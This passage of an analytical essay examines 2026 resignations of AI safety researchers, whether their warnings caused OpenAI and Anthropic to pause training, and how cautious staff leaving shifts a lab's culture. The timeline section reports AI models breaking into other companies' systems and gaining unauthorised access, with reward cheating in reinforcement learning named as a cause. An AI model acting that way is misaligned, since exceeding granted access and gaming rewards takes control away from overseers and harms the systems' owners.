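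In posts quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Coxon wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to build self-improving AI and had justified this by "a belief in its inevitability". Boris Johnson had defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in the same way. Coxon also wrote that OpenAI had dropped products such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up. If he is right, Anthropic's belief that others would race helped to make them race, as in the experiments where people behaved worse because they expected others to. But this is his side of a dispute with Anthropic's leaders over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate an alternative to racing.

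Resigning cost Coxon money. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Nobody has published what the shares would have been worth, and he kept his equity in OpenAI. Still, if he had wanted only attention, he could have waited two months and received the shares too.

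Coxon had less evidence than his audience might have assumed. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A critic in Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific projects that regulators could act on. Coxon gave the public an insider's judgement about where the industry was heading, whereas the Microsoft employees who leaked documents about Unit 8200 had given their company a particular customer to investigate.

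Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic made that judgement harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to produce such a plan. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team there, wrote that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that employees' worry rose with their seniority.

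Coxon's departure gave Hubinger and Marks an announcement to endorse, and their support made him harder to dismiss as a recruit who had lasted four months. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Drake Thomas, offered to "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas had not resigned, though, and presumably doubted that resigning would improve the chance by even that much.

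Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. In February the head of Anthropic's research on safeguards had left, warning that "the world is in peril" (CNN, 2026). American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March, so by September a warning from inside the industry had a more receptive audience (Fortune, 2026). In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) also credits the summer's security incidents and mathematical breakthroughs for the change.

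If the public was ready to listen, Coxon may have been replaceable as a messenger too. Only hours earlier, OpenAI's vice president of research, Aidan Clark, had publicly asked whether things were moving too fast. Pachocki had just warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Another researcher's departure might have caused a similar stir later that autumn. But neither Clark nor Pachocki was leaving, and a resignation is a simpler story than an employee who expresses concern publicly and stays.

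Coxon also urged other researchers to reconsider what they were doing. It is hard to tell whether any left as a result. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarises interviews that New York Magazine published on 5 October with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They had left in different years and for different reasons, so they did not all leave because of Coxon. Some feared losing control of AI, some opposed military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside. OpenAI dismissed three other employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

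There is also no sign that Coxon's absence harmed Anthropic's training. The studies of inventors who died suggest that losing someone does the most harm when that person has worked with the same team for years.

### Did the warnings slow any training?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and some people in the industry credited the July letter. Comparing the dates of the letter and the pauses is a first test of that claim.

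| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models it was testing had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Late July | Anthropic reports that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a more powerful model |
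| 31 August | Anthropic says that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses more incidents and pauses training again |

Coxon can't have caused the first two pauses, because both companies had announced them before he resigned, but the letter came early enough to have contributed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Roon, a well-known commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, had asked whether the pauses were a "Pacing the frontier success story". A week later, Nolan described the pauses as "partly in response" to the letter.

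The security incidents explain the pauses better. They had also helped prompt the letter, so the letter and the pauses would have come close together even if neither had influenced the other. The details of the pauses fit a security problem too. Both companies traced the break-ins partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward and may learn to cheat for it. OpenAI paused this kind of training while it tightened its test environments. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI held back its largest planned run of this kind for longer but continued smaller ones. It had another reason for caution, since tests suggested that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

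Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before anyone signed the letter. OpenAI began its second pause within hours of disclosing further incidents, according to the Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026).

The letter might still have made the pauses easier. A company that stops training risks losing customers to a rival, but that risk looks smaller when the rival's chief scientist has just signed a letter in favour of slowing down. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, so something changed the company's position. A memo or witness connecting the decision to the letter would help settle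 whether the letter played a part, but neither has come to light.

Even if the letter alone caused the delay, the delay was short. OpenAI started its new model exactly a month after the letter appeared, and told reporters that it would be significantly more powerful than Astra. It is unclear whether this was the large run it had been holding back. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company makes for itself after an accident.

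### Effects on policy

Staff probably had more influence on OpenAI's politics than on its model training. Greg Brockman, its president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. The company also backed an Illinois bill on transparency and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), employees said they had helped bring about this change. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, some of whom had been offered hundreds of millions of dollars.

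If the investor is right, executives were responding to an unspoken threat. OpenAI's spokesperson said instead that the company's positions follow from what it sees in its own technology. Curi's other sources said executives expected some regulation and wanted to shape it. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of the employees' influence, because they had criticised that group, whereas the bills would have appealed anyway to any company that expected regulation.

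Members of Congress cited Coxon by name, but his resignation brought publicity to legislative efforts they had already begun. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the resignation by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that week that Sanders had already proposed such legislation, and Representative Lori Trahan, who also reacted to the resignation, had recently introduced a bill to regulate advanced models.

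On 5 October the White House put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on AI's risks and opportunities, with 120 days to report. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) places the appointment "amid growing global calls for AI safety measures". That phrase describes only the timing, and many people besides AI researchers were making those calls. The government also had the break-ins to worry about. The task force has until early 2027 to report, so it can't yet have changed the pace of AI development.

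### What labs still need researchers for

AI company employees had a reason to speak up in 2026 rather than wait. Several told CNN, in a report quoted by Slashdot, that their leverage would shrink as AI got better at improving itself. One researcher who had left a leading company expected the company to replace many of its staff "with models that can do as good a job". Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) blames AI in particular for the declining power of technology workers in general.

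In their June post, Favaro and Clark said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Someone still has to decide what the code is for and whether the results mean anything, so progress has not necessarily increased eightfold. But a strike by people whose main job is writing code would do much less damage than in 2023.

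AI is also beginning to take over research. Deutscher mentions that in April Claude completed a research experiment with little human help. Anthropic concluded that "the human role is narrowing at each step" of AI development, as quoted in HCAMag's *Could AI escape human control?*. According to 不懂经, researchers still had to supply the ideas and direction when Coxon left, but he was frightened that they soon might not have to.

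How much a departure harms a lab also depends on computing power. Training and testing frontier models takes enormous numbers of chips, and a lab that is waiting for chips loses little when one of its programmers leaves. But people who choose experiments well become more valuable when chips are scarce, because each bad choice wastes computing time that the lab can't easily replace. AI systems that replace staff use chips too, so a lab can replace only so many people before it has to take computing power away from training.

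In the elasticity formula, AI systems act like a large pool of outsiders who can start at once, so an employer with enough chips can replace nearly everyone who refuses. AI also makes replacement faster. In 2023, the OpenAI board had only days to find new staff and failed, but a lab that already uses AI for most of its work could shift more of it to the same systems within hours.

Automation could, for a while, give more leverage to the few people who direct the AI systems. Suppose a lab has 900 people who write code and run experiments, and 100 who decide what to try and judge the results, so each of the 100 directs the work of nine others. If AI systems take over from the 900 and do ten times as much, each of the 100 directs the equivalent of 90 people. A strike by all 900 would then achieve little, but if 50 of the 100 walked out, half of a much larger operation would have nobody to direct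 it.

SmarterX quotes an Anthropic scenario in which people continue to set research directions and judge results, while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks something like this is likely. Each person in such a company would account for as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do elsewhere.

This leverage has limits even before AI can set its own directions. If each of the remaining 50 can supervise twice as many systems, the lab loses little. The systems can also keep working for some time on their existing instructions, so a walkout would have to be long to have much effect. Fifty people are easier to organise than a thousand, but also easier to buy off. And many of them would be people like Kaplan and Pachocki, who direct their companies' research and have already signed a letter about its dangers without threatening to stop.

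## Who leaves and who stays

The fewer people a lab needs to direct its research, the more their views matter. When a researcher resigns because the work seems dangerous, the replacement will probably be less worried about it. This is a selection effect, a change in the make-up of a workforce that occurs because people with certain views leave or never join. A refusal can therefore make an employer less careful even if the employer loses no labour.

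### A team that loses half its cautious members

Suppose that 30 people in a team of 100 are cautious and 15 of them resign. The employer fills all 15 posts, but cautious people have become reluctant to apply, so only 10% of the recruits are cautious, or 1.5 people on average. The cautious share of the team falls from 30% to 16.5%. Most of this fall comes from the resignations, because the share would have dropped to 19.5% even if 30% of the recruits had been cautious.

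Suppose the team votes on whether to delay a risky product. All the cautious members vote for the delay, and so do 30% of the others. The delay wins by 51 votes to 49 before the resignations and loses by about 42 to 58 afterwards. If three randomly chosen members interview each job candidate, the chance that at least one interviewer is cautious also drops, from 66% to 42%. The cautious people who stayed now have fewer allies and lose votes they used to win, so some of them may leave as well. The table shows what happens if half the cautious members leave in each round and 10% of recruits are always cautious.

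| Rounds of resignations | Cautious share | Votes for the delay | Interview panels with a cautious member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 51 | 66% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 42 | 42% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 36 | 25% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 33 | 14% |

The effect looks dramatic because the vote was already close. Companies also seldom decide such things by voting. The people who stay after the first round may be those who least mind being outnumbered, in which case fewer will leave later. A single resignation has a much smaller effect. It replaces a certain vote for the delay with a 37% chance of one, so the delay loses 0.63 of a vote on average.

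### Exit, voice and evaporative cooling

Albert Hirschman described a similar process in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He argued that Nigeria's railways stayed so bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who minded bad service most, and would have complained loudest, had switched. The railways could manage without their fares because the state covered the losses. An AI lab with rich investors and plenty of applicants is in much the same position when its most worried researchers can easily move to a rival.

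Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the dangers of AI, applied a related idea to beliefs in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Cults often become more fervent after a prophecy fails. The usual explanation is that people who have given away everything they own for a belief can't bear to admit it was false. Yudkowsky suggested that cults also become more fervent because the most sceptical members leave first, much as a gas cools when its fastest atoms escape. Those who remain are more fanatical on average, even if none of them has changed their mind, and they have lost the people who used to restrain them.

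Yudkowsky offered this as a hypothesis, but the American State Department is a real case. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the government from 1961 to 1966, recalled in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that the anti-communist purges of the 1950s had rid the department of its best China experts. By 1961 the Far East bureau was the department's most rigid regional division, and its staff were generally committed to one policy, isolating China. As the war in Vietnam became more critical, loyal "can-do guys" replaced the specialists, who had grown pessimistic.

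Selection was only part of the cause. The purges had also frightened the officials who kept their jobs, and they remembered what had happened to colleagues who reported frankly from China. Voluntary resignations from a company would not frighten people in the same way.

### Who takes work that others think immoral

In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024), Schneider, Brun and Weber tested experimentally whether people with fewer scruples end up in the jobs that others avoid. They first had 240 students in Zurich report die rolls for money. A student could earn more by lying, at the expense of another person and a charity. They classed the 27.5% who lied for gain as less moral.

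The students then competed in groups of six for jobs advising a client who had to choose among ten options. In the neutral version, the job was to recommend a good option. In the immoral version, it was to recommend the one option that paid the client nothing and cut a donation to UNICEF by the cost of treating one child for malaria. The students who had lied offered to do the immoral job 90.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the others, but the two groups behaved almost identically in the neutral version. The immoral job paid 2.58 Swiss francs more on average than the neutral job, where wages settled towards 2.90 francs.

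Refusing could do some good in that experiment, because a job might stay empty. In a second experiment, with 354 people, each market had four jobs and a computer took any that people turned down, so none stayed empty. The immoral job involved choosing a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and moving 0.60 francs from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. A worker could pay 0.20 francs to move only 0.40, but the computer always moved the full 0.60. Anyone who cared only about results therefore had a reason to take the job and limit the harm.

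Many people still avoided the job. Those with stronger scruples offered to do it 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the rest, and were 21.5 percentage points less likely to end up doing it. Over the last five rounds, the job paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as an equivalent job that moved money towards the gun-safety charity. One participant gave up substantial earnings by walking out of the session, knowing that this would not affect the donations. Like Williams's George, this person apparently wanted no part in the work, whatever the result.

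Across the immoral job and its beneficial counterpart, people with stronger scruples chose the more moral option at their own expense 40% of the time, and the others only 16%. At those rates, this sorting would send about 9% more money to the gun lobby for each immoral job that passed from a more scrupulous worker to a less scrupulous one. But Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that workers chose the more moral option at their own expense 17 percentage points more often in the immoral job than in the beneficial one. Higher wages may explain part of this, and so may a wish to make amends.

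The same pay pattern appears outside the laboratory. In Swiss data, an industry that people rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, depending on which industries and raters the researchers used. They controlled for differences in workers and jobs, but other differences between the industries may have contributed to the gap.

Researchers at AI labs will sort themselves this way only if they disagree about whether the work is wrong, and they do. Goldman (2024) notes in *Exodus at OpenAI* that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three of the best-known researchers in the field, considered fears about AI's threat to humanity overblown. A lab that loses everyone who shares those fears can still hire excellent people who don't.

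### The people who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues who had also left. He has since said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own, which in Hirschman's terms is a preference for exit over voice.

A larger wave of departures came in 2024. In 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, as Lawfare recounts. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat".

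Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that April, said that by August only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had worked there on the long-term safety of very capable AI. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up". These are a critic's estimates, but they are close to the worked example, in which half the cautious members leave. In October Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, also left, and the company disbanded his team.

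Several of the best-known people who left OpenAI kept working in AI. Leike joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who later moved to another new lab, Thinking Machines. Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Kokotajlo set up a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI. These moves made OpenAI's staff less cautious on average and Anthropic's more cautious. Whether that is good for everyone else depends partly on where the danger comes from. If one reckless lab can cause a catastrophe, gathering the cautious people somewhere else is a mistake. If the first lab to build very powerful AI will determine how things go, gathering them in a lab that could be first may help.

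### Did OpenAI become less careful?

The order of events suggests that OpenAI's priorities changed before most of these people left. Five people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that its trouble getting computing power had worsened after the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, six months before the team's leaders resigned. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on research about risks and the growing influence of the company's lobbyists over what it could publish. He attributed this to a shift towards products. If he is right, the departures were a result of that shift.

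OpenAI disputed that it had become less careful. It told Axios (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024) that it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research weeks earlier. It set up a safety committee the same month and later added Zico Kolter, who studies AI security, to its board. The resignations may have prompted some of these changes, in which case leaving also pushed OpenAI toward more caution.

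Later events don't settle the matter. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in August 2024 but supported another in 2026, and employees say their pressure was part of the reason. If the cautious staff had left, hardly anyone should have remained to apply that pressure. However, OpenAI also accepted weaker limits from the Pentagon than Anthropic had demanded. Yet both companies had break-ins by their models that summer, so Anthropic's more cautious staff did not prevent them.

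It is fairly clear that OpenAI lost safety researchers and gave some of them less computing power than they had expected. Their departures may plausibly have made the company even less cautious, but no public evidence separates that effect from the change that drove them out.

### Did founding a rival add to the race?

In the earlier model, where five teams would each take ten years on average, adding a sixth team shortens the expected wait for the first success from 24 months to 20. This overstates the effect of Anthropic's founding, because the founders took some of OpenAI's ability with them. But they also raised billions of dollars, some of which might not otherwise have gone into training AI.

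Anthropic probably sped up AI development. Even if Jacob Coxon is wrong that it largely started the race to build self-improving AI, a well-funded rival with some of OpenAI's best researchers very likely put some pressure on OpenAI. Anthropic may also have acted like the lorries in Hirschman's example, by giving OpenAI's most worried staff an easy alternative to staying and complaining.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it refused the Pentagon's terms as a company, which hundreds of Google employees could not get their own employer to do. The refusal shows that the founders kept some ability to say no, but it doesn't establish that the benefits of Anthropic's work outweigh the harm of speeding up AI development. Judging that would require knowing how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of Anthropic and how much safer it will be.

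### The case for staying

The replacement argument can also count against staying. If someone else would do a refuser's harmful work, someone else might also do a cautious researcher's useful work. The effect of staying depends on how the researcher differs from the likely replacement. In the worked example, nine out of ten recruits are not cautious, so a cautious member who stays is probably keeping out someone who would vote differently.

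The difference may be greatest in safety research. Goldman notes that some of the most effective ways to control today's language models came from people preparing for much more powerful ones. A company that loses such a person may hire someone to work on products instead. People who stay also keep access to information, such as the documents about Unit 8200 that Microsoft employees leaked.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a version of this case when he left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, to help write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He thought that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the only good reason for trying to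 build it was that someone else might anyway. He would prefer a worldwide agreement to hold back.

He still thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading lab can test safety methods on the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He conceded that this comparison might mislead, because it leaves out what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He also worried that the company was absorbing too many of the people concerned about safety.

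Carlsmith didn't think his choice depended on this judgement. He thought a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, though he accepted that new staff should by default expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. This makes the case for staying much stronger for someone studying how models deceive people than for someone making models more capable.

He also considered the objection that Anthropic should stop racing because it wants everyone to stop. He replied that some competitors would continue regardless, so Anthropic would not be stopping as part of a general halt. That answer is reasonable if he is right about those competitors, though acting on that belief can make them more likely to continue.

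### The case for leaving

People who stay improve their employer's reputation. Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic would signal some approval of the company, and he wrote his essay partly to say how little approval he intended. But most people who hear that someone well known for worrying about AI works there will never read the essay. Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind partly to stop improving the company's image.

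The Johnson administration used its doubters in this way during the Vietnam War. According to Thomson, officials thought doubters were the best people to reassure critics of the war. One doubtful colleague spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he tried but failed to add a question mark to the title.

Doubters inside the government became comfortable. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had the recognised role of arguing against escalation. Thomson thought that Ball felt good for having spoken and that his colleagues felt good for having listened, but the war kept growing. Others kept quiet to stay "effective" for a later, more important argument. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. He conceded that the war might have escalated faster without Ball.

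Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay and added that the more harm an organisation can do, the more its worried members feel they must stay to prevent the worst. Someone who reasons like this will never find a good time to resign, because staying seems to have worked if things go well, and leaving seems irresponsible if they go badly.

Researchers' views can also drift. Carlsmith planned to keep talking to people outside Anthropic because he thinks people easily absorb the opinions around them. Kokotajlo still thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI, but he regretted not leaving sooner. He said it was unsurprising that AI companies concluded that their winning the race would benefit humanity, since their staff had every incentive to believe it.

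Part of that incentive is money. Employees who own shares lose money by slowing their company down, and Carlsmith admitted that this could bias him. He decided to accept shares for now because he could give much of the money away and valued the security. Owning shares might even help someone persuade colleagues, but only if that person does argue for a costly delay, which they would plainly not be doing for the money.

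The most damaging objection is that insiders may have little influence anyway. The Superalignment team had a famous leader, a public promise of computing power and a mandate from the company, but still struggled to get the chips it needed. Google's managers never properly evaluated Alex Turner's proposal on military contracts. Neither case rules out quieter successes, which seldom become public.

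### Evidence that would help to decide

Kokotajlo's figures count people, so they don't measure influence on a lab's decisions. The best evidence of that influence would be the lab's own records, which could show how often someone raised a safety objection, whether it delayed a release or added a safeguard, and whether such objections became rarer after cautious people left.

Records alone would not show whether the departures caused a change. Researchers could study cautious employees who left for reasons unrelated to the work, such as illness or a partner's job, much as economists used sudden deaths to study scientists. If teams became less careful after losing such employees, and similar teams did not, the selection effect would be a likely cause. A study could also record what the replacements worked on, since the case for staying depends on replacements doing less useful work than the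 people who left would have done.

To find out whether views drift, someone would have to ask new recruits in confidence how dangerous they think the work is, and ask again each year. They would also have to ask people who had turned down similar jobs, for comparison. If only the recruits became less worried, they might have learned something reassuring or absorbed the opinions around them. Comparing the recruits' answers shortly before and after they sold their shares would help show whether money was responsible.

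An individual researcher can't wait for such studies, but can write down before joining what would justify leaving. Carlsmith did this for his freedom to write publicly, saying he would treat its loss as a strong reason to leave. He also thought Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, but he was much vaguer about how anyone would know when to do so.
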